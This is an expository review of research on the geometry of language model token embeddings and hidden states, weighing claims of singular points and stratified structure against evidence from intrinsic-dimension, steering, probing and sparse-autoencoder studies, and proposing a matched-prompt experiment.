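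A better argument for instability is that training could make the map steep near a pinch, because words with different uses are crowded together there. Suppose that "mole" is a pinch, with one word about skin 0.01 units away on one sheet and one word about spies 0.01 units away on the other. Those two words are at most 0.02 units apart, but they need very different continuations. If their outputs have to differ by one unit, the sensitivity ratio between them is at least 50.

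This mechanism could work, but it depends on distances between actual tokens. It would work just as well on a smooth surface where two unrelated words happened to be close together, but not at a pinch with no tokens nearby. If the vector of an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of its senses, as Arora and colleagues found for older word vectors, the words for each sense are far from it and the crowding doesn't occur. It is therefore more natural to measure how far each token is from its nearest neighbour with a different use, which requires no test for singular points.

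Robinson and colleagues also mention that interpolation and extrapolation are less reliable where a surface curves sharply. This matters when someone fits a surface to the embeddings and estimates values between the tokens, but a language model that reads ordinary text never has to do this with its input embeddings.

### Does prompt sensitivity support the claim?

Small changes to wording or layout can alter a model's answers. Robinson and colleagues cite several studies that found this, including work by Sclar, Choi, Tsvetkov and Suhr on prompt formatting. To explain this, Robinson and colleagues suggest that tokens with similar meanings may have very different neighbourhoods, so that replacing one with another moves the model from a regular region to an irregular one.

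Irregular tokens seem too rare to explain much of this sensitivity. A prompt of 100 tokens drawn uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one token that fails the manifold test, and about a 4% chance of containing at least one of the 19 tokens that fail the fiber-bundle tests. These figures are rough because real prompts use common tokens much more often than rare ones. The tests may also miss many singular points, but there is no evidence yet that undetected points explain the sensitivity.

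Prompt sensitivity also has causes that would exist even if the token subspace were perfectly smooth. A change in layout can make a prompt resemble a different kind of document from the training text, and the model has learned to continue different kinds of documents differently. Generation also magnifies small differences, because each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next. Even without this effect, if a rewording gives each of 100 output tokens an independent 1% chance of changing, the whole answer stays the same only 37% of the time. And when a model always picks the most likely token, a change of a tenth of a percentage point in probability can change the choice between two nearly equal candidates.

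Robinson and colleagues also expect that a prompt with irregular tokens can't be moved from Llemma to Mistral without significant changes, even though the two models have the same token set. But the models differ in all their later layers and their training data as well as their embeddings, so different answers to the same prompt wouldn't show that the embeddings were responsible.

### An experiment with matched prompts

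The direct test would compare otherwise similar prompts with and without irregular tokens. Robinson and colleagues leave experiments on response variability to future work, and no published study seems to have made this comparison.

GPT-2 would be a convenient model to start with, because it is small and has the most rejections. Each of its 66 irregular tokens needs several control tokens that passed the tests and have a similar frequency, vector length and grammatical role. The controls should also match the irregular token in whether they can only begin a word. Matching frequency is especially important because under-trained tokens can cause strange output whatever their neighbourhood looks like.

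The experimenter would put each irregular token and its controls into the same sentences, make the same small edit to each sentence, and measure how much the edit changes the exact probabilities for the next token. For "donor", one sentence might begin "The donor arrived late, so the meeting", and the edit might change "arrived" to "came". The same pair of sentences with "sponsor" would serve as a control. If Robinson and colleagues are right, the edit should change the probabilities more, on average, in the sentences with irregular tokens.

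A second measurement would test the geometric explanation more directly. To estimate the sensitivity ratio at a token, one can move its embedding by a small fraction of the distance to its nearest neighbour, in many random directions, and divide the change in the output by the size of the move. If edits to irregular tokens changed the output more than other edits did, but the sensitivity ratios at those tokens were normal, the cause would probably be how the model uses those words rather than an unusually sharp change in output around their embeddings.

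With 66 irregular tokens, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.35 standard deviations at the 5% level. With only the 19 tokens that fail the fiber-bundle tests, the difference would have to be about 0.64 standard deviations for the same chance of detection, so a null result for that group would rule out only fairly large effects. Testing all 66 tokens, with five controls each, in two versions of each of 50 sentences would require 39,600 short prompts, which an ordinary computer could process with GPT-2 in an afternoon.

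## Are the hidden states inside the model also built from separate pieces?

The embedding table has to give "mole" one vector for all its senses. After the first layer, attention has mixed in the surrounding words, so "mole" meaning a skin blemish can have a different vector from "mole" meaning a spy. Because the two senses no longer have to share a point, results for the embeddings don't establish whether the hidden states in later layers are also built from separate pieces.

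There are also far more possible hidden states than token embeddings. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{4814}$ different sequences of 1,024 tokens, so researchers can collect as many hidden states as they like by running the model on independently chosen texts. However, the shape of the resulting point cloud depends on which texts they choose.

### One cluster for each word

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a hidden state in an early layer still contains much of the token's embedding. We therefore expect the states of one word to stay close together at first. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) tested this with Wikipedia passages that each ended in a chosen noun. They recorded the noun's hidden state at every layer of Qwen3-8B. Each dataset had 10,000 passages, but the number of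 different nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000.

In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same noun. In the last layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the datasets with the most nouns, probably because these layers mainly represent the next token. This is still far above the share expected by chance, which is about 0.0002 with 5,000 nouns. Osman and colleagues did not separate the senses of each noun, so we don't know whether the cluster for an ambiguous word splits in two.

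The clusters change what a dimension estimate means. The estimator they used compares a state's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour with its distance to the neighbour half as far down the list. With $k = 128$, and as long as each noun's states stay together, the result depends on the dataset as follows:

| Nouns in the dataset | Passages per noun | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour | What the estimate describes |
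|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | Same noun | Same noun | One noun across contexts |
| 100 | 100 | Same noun | Another noun | A mixture |
| 250 | 40 | Another noun | Another noun | How nouns are arranged |

With $N$ passages in total, the change begins at $N/k$ nouns, or about 78 here. This formula held for all eight models Osman and colleagues tested, which had between 410 million and 12 billion parameters.

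How often words repeat in a sample can change which part of speech appears to have the higher dimension. In a sample of ordinary text, nouns appeared to have a higher dimension than prepositions. But the sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, so the estimate compared different nouns with one another while mostly comparing repeated uses of the same preposition. When both groups had 25 words with 400 passages each, prepositions had the higher dimension.

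The estimated dimension is lower within a word's cluster than between words, so it rises as the neighbourhood grows. In the tests of Robinson and colleagues, such a rise would be evidence against a fiber bundle, but empty space between smooth clusters could also produce it, as with the clumps of short embeddings. The hidden states seem to form separate groups, at least in the early and middle layers, but the estimates don't show whether the groups touch at singular points.

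### Dimension around one state and across layers

In *Less is More*, Ruppik and colleagues (2025) estimated the dimension around individual hidden states. They sampled 60,000 states from 7,000 pieces of text and applied the two-nearest-neighbour method to each state's 128 nearest neighbours. In the last layer of RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with 768-dimensional hidden states, the median estimate for a set of dialogues was about 7, and the middle half ranged from about 5.5 to 8.

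They take this spread as evidence that the cloud has no single dimension. Some of the spread must be sampling error. If the distance ratios are independent, that error is $1/\sqrt{128}$, or about 9%, for 128 neighbours. If the true dimension were 7 everywhere, the middle half of the estimates would run from about 6.6 to 7.4. The observed range is three times as wide, so sampling error probably can't explain all of it, but uneven density could explain the rest. The spread shrinks when the neighbourhoods are larger.

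Training changes the dimension too. When Ruppik and colleagues trained BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa, to recognise emotions, the mean dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25 after one pass through the data, then rose to about 8 as the model began to overfit. In another experiment, further training of RoBERTa on dialogues lowered the dimension of hidden states for dialogues but hardly changed it for text from Wikipedia or Reddit. Ruppik and colleagues warn against comparing absolute values between models, because the estimates depend on the sample and the neighbourhood size.

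Other studies estimate a single intrinsic dimension for each layer. Valeriani and colleagues (2023) and Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that this dimension peaks in the middle layers. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with the final hidden states of 50,000 100-word Wikipedia sequences. Every model tested had a middle peak, and OLMo, Pythia and Qwen also had a second peak near the last layer.

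The middle peak seems to be real, since Osman and colleagues found it both within and between words. They also found a second, sharper peak, but only in datasets where the estimate was switching between within-word and between-word distances, and they consider it an artefact. The late peak in ordinary text may have the same cause. Common words appear many times in a sample of ordinary text and rare ones may appear only once, so the estimate mixes the two kinds of distance.

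*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports that the hidden states of models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families have dimensions of about 15 to 22 and uniformly low curvature, and takes both as support for a single smooth manifold. But a low dimension is compatible with many separate pieces, as it was for the embeddings, and the same study finds that the states become more clustered from layer to layer. The dimension estimates themselves may also be unreliable. Osman and colleagues report that Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, showed that common estimators don't track the true dimension of a network's representations.

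### Models that assume separate pieces

Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, tried to find the strata directly. They combined 500 texts from each of six sources, including film reviews, tweets and news articles, and took vectors from the last layer of several models. They trained a mixture of experts, a set of small models plus a gate that sets how much each one contributes. Seven experts approximated each vector by combining between 8 and 32 learned directions, and the method sorted the vectors into five strata. For each stratum, they counted the perpendicular directions needed to account for 75% of the variance.

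| Model | Dimensions of the five strata, in ascending order |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 5, 10, 11, 13, 15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2, 4, 13, 16, 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3, 4, 8, 9, 12 |

Li and Sarwate conclude that the hidden states form a stratified space, but the pieces could easily come from their method. They set the number of strata to five in advance, so the method would have divided any set of points into five, and they report no control with points from a single manifold.

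Counting flat directions can also give different results for pieces of the same dimension. If we cut a circle into a three-quarter arc and a quarter arc, it takes two directions to capture 75% of the variance in the longer arc but only one in the shorter arc.

The experts provide little evidence that the strata differ in dimension. If the gate had used all seven experts equally, the average number of directions would have been 20. For RoBERTa's five strata, the averages were between 19.5 and 20.7. In Llama, the average was 18.4 for a stratum of dimension 2 and 18.6 for one of dimension 16. The results do show that texts from similar sources tend to lie near each other, but this could also happen on a single manifold.

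*From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses far more data, with 100 million hidden states for each mixture it fits to Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. Each mixture covers the cloud of hidden states with many small regions, each with a few main directions. Gemma's regions mostly group states by token, while Llama's more often group them by meaning. The user chooses how many regions to fit, and choosing more makes them narrower. The study treats several neighbouring regions as flat pieces that together approximate one curved manifold, so the borders between regions are not evidence of breaks in the cloud's shape.

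*Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) uses a volume-growth analysis, closer to the tests of Robinson and colleagues, to study a transformer trained to play a game. It rejects both the manifold and fiber bundle hypotheses and finds that the local dimension generally spikes before the player reaches a goal. The transformer's inputs are observations of the game, so these results are at most suggestive for language models.

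### Smooth curves for single concepts

Researchers who study one concept at a time often find simple, smooth shapes. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of why. Building on earlier work by Engels and colleagues, they write the hidden state for an input $x$ as a sum over the features present in it:

$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f \in F(x)} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x).$$

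A feature is a concept such as colour. The number $\rho_f(x)$ is its strength, and $v_f(x)$ is a vector of length 1 whose direction gives its value, such as a particular hue. If the values and the directions correspond continuously and one-to-one, the directions have the same topology as the values. Hues then form a loop, years form a curve with two ends, and a concept with seven separate values forms seven points.

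Distances can correspond as well. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Suppose that for nearby values, the cosine similarity is a smooth function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between the values. Since $g(0) = 1$, the squared distance between the vectors is

$$2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\, d^2.$$

Any path in the concept therefore becomes a path $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long on the curve. The curve can still bend through many dimensions. Modell and colleagues think this is useful because it lets later layers compute more functions of the value with simple linear operations.

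One test of the theory used the years 1900 to 1999 in layer 7 of the smallest GPT-2 model. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, isolated the year from everything else in the state. The resulting points formed a winding curve, and their order along it almost perfectly matched the order of the years, with a rank correlation above 0.99. The test didn't show whether the model uses this curve.

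### How a model counts characters

The strongest evidence that a model uses such a curve comes from a study of line breaks. Some documents limit the length of each line, so a model that predicts their text has to predict where the lines end. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the model should predict a line break. A shorter word, such as "tin", would fit on the line.

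Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the company Anthropic, does this. They found the curve in three steps:

1. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones, with limits from 15 to 150 characters.
2. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the hidden states after layer 2 over all tokens at that position in a line.
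3. They used principal component analysis on the 150 averages. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance, and within those six dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve, similar to a helix.

The curve alone could be a by-product that the model ignores, so they intervened in two ways. First, they set the part of the hidden state in the curve's subspace to zero. This made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise. Second, they changed the count at the end of the aluminum example. If $\mu_{42}$ is the average state for 42 characters and $\mu_c$ is the average for some other count $c$, they replaced the hidden state $a$ with

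$$a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

Replacing only the part of the hidden state in the six-dimensional subspace changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers made this change in three neighbouring early layers and adjusted the count at the previous token to match. This test used a single example, but together with the broader first test it is good evidence that the model uses this curve to count.

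Gurnee and colleagues also found how the model compares the count with the line limit. A second curve represents the length of earlier lines. Certain attention heads, the units that compute attention weights, rotate one curve relative to the other so that a count aligns with a slightly larger line length. The match is strongest when the line of text is nearly full. This would not work if the counts lay on a straight line through the latent space, because a linear operation can only stretch or shift such a line.

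The hidden states show no visible gaps between neighbouring character counts, even though counts are whole numbers and the "curve" could therefore have been 150 separate points. When Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to read the count from the hidden state, the typical error was about 5 characters, so the states for 42 and 43 characters must overlap heavily.

### Is the circle of weekdays continuous?

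Weekdays are the standard example of a circular concept. Engels and colleagues found that the states for the seven days form a circle in calendar order, and that phrases such as "early morning" move a state slightly towards the previous day. This suggests that the arc between two days might represent the time of day. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the states for the seven days and found that moving a state along it changed the output smoothly.

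Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the circle is seven separate states. They fitted the same kind of curve in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, then moved the weekday's state along it in equal steps. In layer 2 of Llama, this changed the output little near each weekday and quickly in between. The output changed smoothly only when they intervened in layer 28, near the end of the model.

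They also looked for anything that might occupy the arcs:

- **Time of day.** Clock times moved the states by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving a state halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.
- **Uncertainty.** For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the states moved towards the centre of the circle. They stayed near the spoke of one day or the other and did not fill the arc between them.
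- **Ordinary web text.** States for the same weekday were widely scattered, by about 0.65 times the circle's radius. Most of this came from contexts that shifted all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues had subtracted the common shift, the scatter was 0.23, compared with a spacing of 0.90 between neighbouring days.

The staircase is the least certain part of this evidence. It partly reflects the model's output scores for the names of weekdays, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model normally uses. The results from ordinary text are stronger evidence. The gap between two weekdays is about four times the scatter, while the gap between two character counts is only about a fifth of the typical error in reading the count. These measurements aren't exactly comparable, but the contrast explains why a continuous curve describes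 counts well and weekdays poorly.

### Smooth concepts in a cloud with several dimensions

The studies of single concepts and the studies of whole clouds of hidden states don't contradict each other, because they examine different objects. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over everything except the character count, and Modell and colleagues isolated one of the features that add up to a hidden state. Both methods remove most of the variation in the hidden states, so a smooth curve found this way is little evidence about the shape of the whole cloud.

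The formula for $\Psi(x)$ shows how smooth concepts could combine into an irregular shape. For example, a colour feature has both a hue and a strength. The hues form a loop, so the feature's states fill a two-dimensional cone whose tip is at strength zero. A feature for Arabic text has only a strength, so its states form a one-dimensional ray. If the two features never occur together and their strengths can fall to zero, the cone and the ray meet at a single point, where the dimension changes even though the loop of hues is smooth.

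If colour and Arabic text can occur together at any strengths, their sums instead fill a region that is three-dimensional everywhere. So whether the whole cloud has the same dimension everywhere depends on which features occur together. The theory assumes that each hidden state contains only a few of a very large number of features, so most combinations would never occur, and we should expect many pieces of different dimensions. Gaps would separate these pieces if every feature has a minimum strength when it is present. A little noise in other directions, as in the idealised model of Wang and colleagues, would blur the pieces at short distances.

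The weekday experiment supports the assumption that a hidden state is a sum of features. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the weekday at the end of a text with each of the other six, the seven hidden states kept nearly the same arrangement in every context. Changing the context mainly moved the whole arrangement and sometimes changed its size, as we would expect if each state were the sum of a context part and a weekday part whose strength can vary.

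That is still only one concept with seven values. A broader test would count the active features in each of many hidden states of the same word and check whether the local dimension rises with that count. With different words, the estimate could jump from one word's cluster to another, as it did in the comparison of nouns and prepositions.

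## What would singular points change for methods that interpret representations?

A singular point can mislead an interpretability method only if the method relies on the shape of the embeddings or hidden states around that point. No published study seems to show a method failing for this reason. The documented failures of several methods mostly come from smooth curves or from how the method samples neighbourhoods.

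### Methods that need a surface

The distance between two tokens along a surface is the length of the shortest path that stays on it. Programs estimate this distance by linking each token to its nearest neighbours and adding up the links along the shortest route. A single token can change the estimate drastically. If a wire is bent into a hairpin with limbs 10 units long and a gap of 0.1 units between its ends, the ends are about 20 units apart along the wire. A token in the gap can link them and reduce the estimated distance to 0.1. An ambiguous word such as "mole" could create a similar short cut between words about skin and words about spies.

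Robinson and colleagues warn that distances along the token subspace can be very unstable and may not match differences in meaning. The hairpin supports the claim about instability, although it is a smooth shape with a small reach. Robinson and colleagues don't measure these distances for any model, so the claim about meaning is untested.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* reports that distances along a curve through hidden states can match distances between a model's outputs more closely than straight-line distances do. The study fitted one curve to Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states for a concept and another to its output probabilities. Distances along the two curves had correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. With straight-line distances between the hidden states, the correlations fell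 to 0.89, 0.53, 0.71 and 0.36 respectively.

However, the high correlations are partly to be expected. If the letters are evenly spaced along both curves, the distance along each curve between the $i$-th and $j$-th letters is proportional to $|i-j|$, so the correlation is 1 even if the two curves bend differently.

UMAP draws a map of the tokens, usually in two dimensions, by linking each token to its nearest neighbours and placing linked tokens close together. It assumes that the tokens cover a manifold evenly, and it rescales the distances around each token to fit. It also gives every token a full-strength link to its nearest neighbour, so a token far from all the others still looks attached to something. A UMAP map therefore can't reveal a singular point or a change of dimension. But no two-dimensional map could preserve even a smooth 14-dimensional shape, and 14 is the median estimate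 for GPT-2 at the larger radius. Robinson and colleagues quote a warning from UMAP's creators that it may not be the best choice when global structure matters most.

A single intrinsic dimension for a whole model is a harmless summary of how crowded the tokens are, but it can cause errors when used to set how many directions a method keeps around each token. If a method keeps 16 directions everywhere because the global figure is 16, it will discard real structure where the local dimension is higher and keep noise where it is lower. These errors come from varying dimension rather than singular points. They would also occur for data on a smooth sphere and a separate smooth loop, which differ in dimension but have no singular points.

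### Methods that use only the vector space

Cosine similarity, nearest neighbours and linear probes don't require the vectors to lie on a surface. The cosine similarity of two vectors is defined whenever neither is zero. A linear probe reads a property from a hidden state by taking a weighted sum of its entries, so its output changes at the same rate everywhere in the latent space.

A pinch can still make the results harder to interpret. If "mole" is an equal mixture of two perpendicular sense vectors, its cosine similarity with each is 0.71, while their similarity with each other is 0. Its nearest neighbours may then include both words about skin and words about spies. This list describes the embedding correctly, and the same mixing can occur on a smooth sphere, halfway between two perpendicular vectors.

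*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* shows that steering vectors can be transferred between models without any knowledge of the embeddings' shape. It compared the cosine similarities among 20,000 tokens in different models and found strong agreement within most model families. It then fitted a linear map from one model's output vectors to another's and used the map to transfer steering vectors. These vectors changed the second model's behaviour in the intended direction, even though the two models' hidden states had different sizes. This is limited evidence about input embeddings, because agreement was poor for the input tables of the larger Llama 3 models, which store their output vectors separately.

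A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to a hidden state to change the output. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the observation behind the method, which is that models represent many concepts, such as truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, as directions. In the notation of *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), steering replaces a hidden state $v$ with $v + m\,d$, where $d$ is the direction and $m$ the strength. At the end of the model, the probability of the next token $y$ is proportional to

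$$\exp\left(v^\top \gamma(y)\right),$$

where $\gamma(y)$ is the output vector of $y$. Adding $m\,d$ to this final state therefore changes the log-odds of token $y$ against token $z$ by exactly $m\,d^\top(\gamma(y)-\gamma(z))$, whatever shape the hidden states form. At an earlier layer the effect is less predictable, because the remaining layers have to process a vector that may be unlike any they normally receive.

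Weekdays show how this can go wrong. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 units from the centre, 0.81 from the nearest days (Tuesday and Wednesday) and 1.22 from the furthest (Saturday). In the *Manifold Steering* study, moving hidden states along such lines made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any single day. Moving along the fitted curve instead shifted the probability from each day to the next.

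The study also measured how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal outputs over the whole path:

| Concept | Cumulative distance, fitted curve | Cumulative distance, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found the same contrast when steering a model between probability distributions with different means. Steering along a straight line took the predictions far from the intended distributions, while steering along a curve fitted to the hidden states kept them closer.

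These results are good evidence that straight lines can fail, but they provide little evidence about smoothness. The fitted curve passes through the average states for Tuesday and Wednesday on its way to Thursday, so it stays near normal hidden states by construction. A path of straight segments through the same averages would also do this, despite having corners. If it worked equally well, the benefit would come from staying near the data, not from smoothness. *Why Steering Works* (2026) does not assume a particular geometry either. It models the damage with a factor that falls as steering strength grows, assuming that stronger steering moves hidden states further from where they normally lie.

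### Reading a hidden state through the output vocabulary

Researchers often interpret a hidden state by comparing it with the output vector of every token and listing the tokens with the highest scores. Robinson and colleagues suggest that irregularities make this method unreliable, because a small change in the latent space may produce an unstable result.

The formula for the scores rules out that kind of instability. If the hidden state moves by $\delta$, the log-odds of $y$ against $z$ change by at most

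$$|\delta|\;|\gamma(y)-\gamma(z)|.$$

If two output vectors are 2 units apart, moving the state by 0.01 units changes the odds between their tokens by at most about 2%, whether or not the state is at a singular point. Models usually rescale the state before this step, which changes the bound but doesn't make it depend on the neighbours. Robinson and colleagues base their suggestion on a projection of Mistral's input embeddings, but Mistral uses a separate table of output vectors to compute these odds.

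The method has a different weakness in early layers. Training fits the output vectors to the final hidden state, so they may be a poor match for states that many layers have yet to change.

### Averages and local principal components

Averaging relies on the shape being nearly flat between the points. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of two points 0.2 units apart is only 0.005 units from the circle. If the two points lie on different wires that meet at a right angle, each at the same distance from the corner, the midpoint is 0.07 units from the nearest wire. When the points are 0.02 units apart, the error is 0.00005 on the circle and 0.007 at the corner. The error shrinks with the square of the distance between the points on the circle, but only in proportion to that distance at the corner. A singular point therefore undermines the usual justification for averaging, that the error becomes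 negligible for close neighbours.

Local principal components, which count the directions needed to account for, say, 95% of the variance among a token's neighbours, have a similar problem. Suppose that a line passes through a plane at right angles. The line has $\lambda = 100$ points per unit of length, and the plane has $\sigma = 1{,}000$ per unit of area. In a ball of radius $r$ around the junction, the share of the variance that lies along the line is

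$$\frac{2\lambda/3}{\pi\sigma r/2 + 2\lambda/3}.$$

At a radius of 0.4 this is 9.6%, so the two directions of the plane don't reach 95% and the method reports three. Neither piece has more than two dimensions. At a radius of 1 the line's share is 4.1%, and the method reports two. The answer also depends on where the ball is centred:

| Radius | At the junction | On the line, 0.5 units from the junction | On the plane, 0.5 units from the junction |
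|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The threshold matters just as much. At the junction, the dimension estimated from principal components changes from three to two at a radius of 0.81 for a 95% threshold, but at 0.38 for 90% and 4.2 for 99%. At a radius of 0.4, principal components with a 95% threshold therefore give 3, while counting neighbours, the method of Robinson and colleagues, would give a slope of about 1.9. Both standard methods are working correctly. They differ because principal components measure how many directions a flat space needs to hold the neighbours, while the slope measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with the radius.

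A smooth surface can also produce a third direction, but that direction disappears as the neighbourhood shrinks. On a sphere of radius 1, for example, it appears only when the neighbourhood's radius exceeds about 1. At the junction, the third direction appears as the neighbourhood shrinks and stays until there are too few points to measure. Varying the radius can therefore help to distinguish curvature from a junction, provided that there are enough neighbours.

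Token embeddings rarely provide enough neighbours to estimate local dimension reliably. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* scores a token by counting directions among its 1,200 nearest neighbours. In GPT2-medium, whose embeddings have 1,024 entries, the listed scores range from 508 for "56" to 635 for "oit". The paper's control, a random Gaussian cloud with no low-dimensional structure, scores 611, so these scores are weak evidence that the tokens lie on a lower-dimensional manifold, as the paper suggests. They mostly reflect the sample size and the threshold, though the ordering of the tokens may still be informative.

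### Sparse autoencoders on curved features

Sparse autoencoders handle some junctions well. If the line and the plane from the example meet at the origin, two opposite directions are enough for the line and four for the plane, even though the learned directions can't have negative strengths. A point on the line then uses one direction and a point on the plane uses two, so the number of active directions matches the dimension of each piece. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) considers data drawn from several separate manifolds and likewise notes that, after suitable training, a sparse autoencoder can use different directions for different samples.

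Curved features cause more trouble. If a sparse autoencoder has to represent a circle of radius 1 with only one active direction for each point, the mean squared error is 0.18 with 4 evenly spaced directions, 0.05 with 8, and 0.006 with 24. Although the circle is a single feature, the autoencoder can reduce the error by dividing the circle among more directions, each of which covers a shorter arc.

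In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ask whether a sparse autoencoder could use so many directions to cover curved features that too few remain for rarer features. They assume that the $i$-th most common feature has frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the error on a curved feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ directions cover it. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, most new directions go to common curved features. In one simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a single curved feature, an autoencoder with 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

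If one direction is active at a time, covering a feature of local dimension $D$ reduces the squared error roughly as $n^{-2/D}$, so $\beta$ is $2/D$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the problem would begin above four dimensions, so it would affect a ten-dimensional feature but not a circle.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real models, because neither $\alpha$ nor the shape of real features is known. But they found a reason for optimism in their toy data, where the autoencoders soon stopped dividing the shape when the points varied in strength as well as direction. Hidden states in language models may well vary in this way.

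Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked at real hidden states, from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguish several ways in which an autoencoder can represent a curved feature:

- In capture, a small fixed group of directions spans the flat space that contains the whole curve.
- In shattering, each direction covers its own part of the curve, and different parts use almost entirely different directions.
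- In dilution, many overlapping directions share the curve, and no small group is enough.

Five types of autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens mostly showed dilution. Accuracy kept improving well after there were more directions than the flat space around each curve would need. For calendar years, some directions responded to the final digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

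Someone who interprets the model by inspecting only the final-digit direction would not discover that it represents years on a curve. Bhalla and colleagues argue that the same fragmentation explains why steering with a single direction is often unreliable and why different training runs find different directions. Both explanations are plausible, but their experiments mainly show the fragmentation and don't rule out other causes.

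The directions for one curve can be hard to find because they may point different ways. Bhalla and colleagues group directions by how often they are active together, using a statistical model that separates direct links from indirect ones. Two directions that share a curve may be active together unusually often or unusually rarely, and either pattern counts as a link. On colours, weekdays and temperature, this method separated the groups much better than cosine similarity did. But the comparison used only three directions for each concept, and Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround.

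None of this depends on singular points. The controlled tests used circles, spheres, helices and other simple shapes. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word "manifold" partly out of convention and partly out of hope. Their results show that curvature alone is enough to make individual directions misleading.

### Fitting each region separately

*From Directions to Regions* avoids a global list of directions. It describes a hidden state as

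$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are that region's own directions, and $\epsilon$ is noise.

The study tested how well this description isolates a single fact in a hidden state, such as the continent a place belongs to. It changed only the selected part of the state and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended. For continents in Gemma-2-2B, the regional method scored 85.7%, compared with 71.7% for sparse autoencoders and 70.0% for ordinary principal components. The advantage was smaller for countries, where the three methods scored 60.0%, 56.1% and 53.0%, respectively. On a multiple-choice task in Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary principal components scored 74.3%, higher than the regional method's 70.5%, and a supervised method scored 91.7%.

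Steering towards a region's centre also worked better than steering with sparse autoencoders in most settings. In Gemma it roughly doubled the median score, which combines fluency with how well the text matches the intended concept. Simple prompting still did better.

These gains support local methods, but they aren't evidence of separate strata. The method gives every region ten directions, so it can't show whether the dimension varies between regions. To learn more, one could let the number of directions vary too and check whether predictions on new text improve.

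### Do explanations based on smooth dynamics still apply?

Robinson and colleagues write that most explanations of language models as dynamical systems assume that the token subspace is a manifold, and that these explanations may therefore not apply to current models. A dynamical system is a rule that moves a point through a space. Transformers fit this description because each layer adds an update to the hidden state:

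$$h^{i+1} = h^i + F^i(h^i).$$

The cited works don't establish the claim. The first, by Narayanan and Mitter, is about how many samples it takes to fit a manifold. The second, from 2015, is about manifolds in deep learning generally, and the third is about language models that predict the behaviour of physical and mathematical systems. None of them treats the layers of a language model as a dynamical system.

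The update acts on the full latent space, which is smooth. Robinson and colleagues concede that this space is a manifold, but object that the model only acts on the token subspace. The objection doesn't affect the basic mathematics. Multiplying the derivatives of the layers, $I + DF^i$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, gives the final state's response to a small change in one embedding. These derivatives depend on the model's weights and the current prompt, and they exist whether or not the other tokens form a manifold. Starting points on two crossing lines cause no difficulty either, because a smooth rule can move both lines together with their crossing.

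The claim is right about a narrower class of explanations, those that try to replace the 768 coordinates of GPT-2's latent space with a few coordinates on the token subspace. These explanations require a fixed number of coordinates, so they fail where the dimension changes. Where two curves cross, one coordinate isn't enough, even though each curve is one-dimensional, because it doesn't determine which curve to follow.

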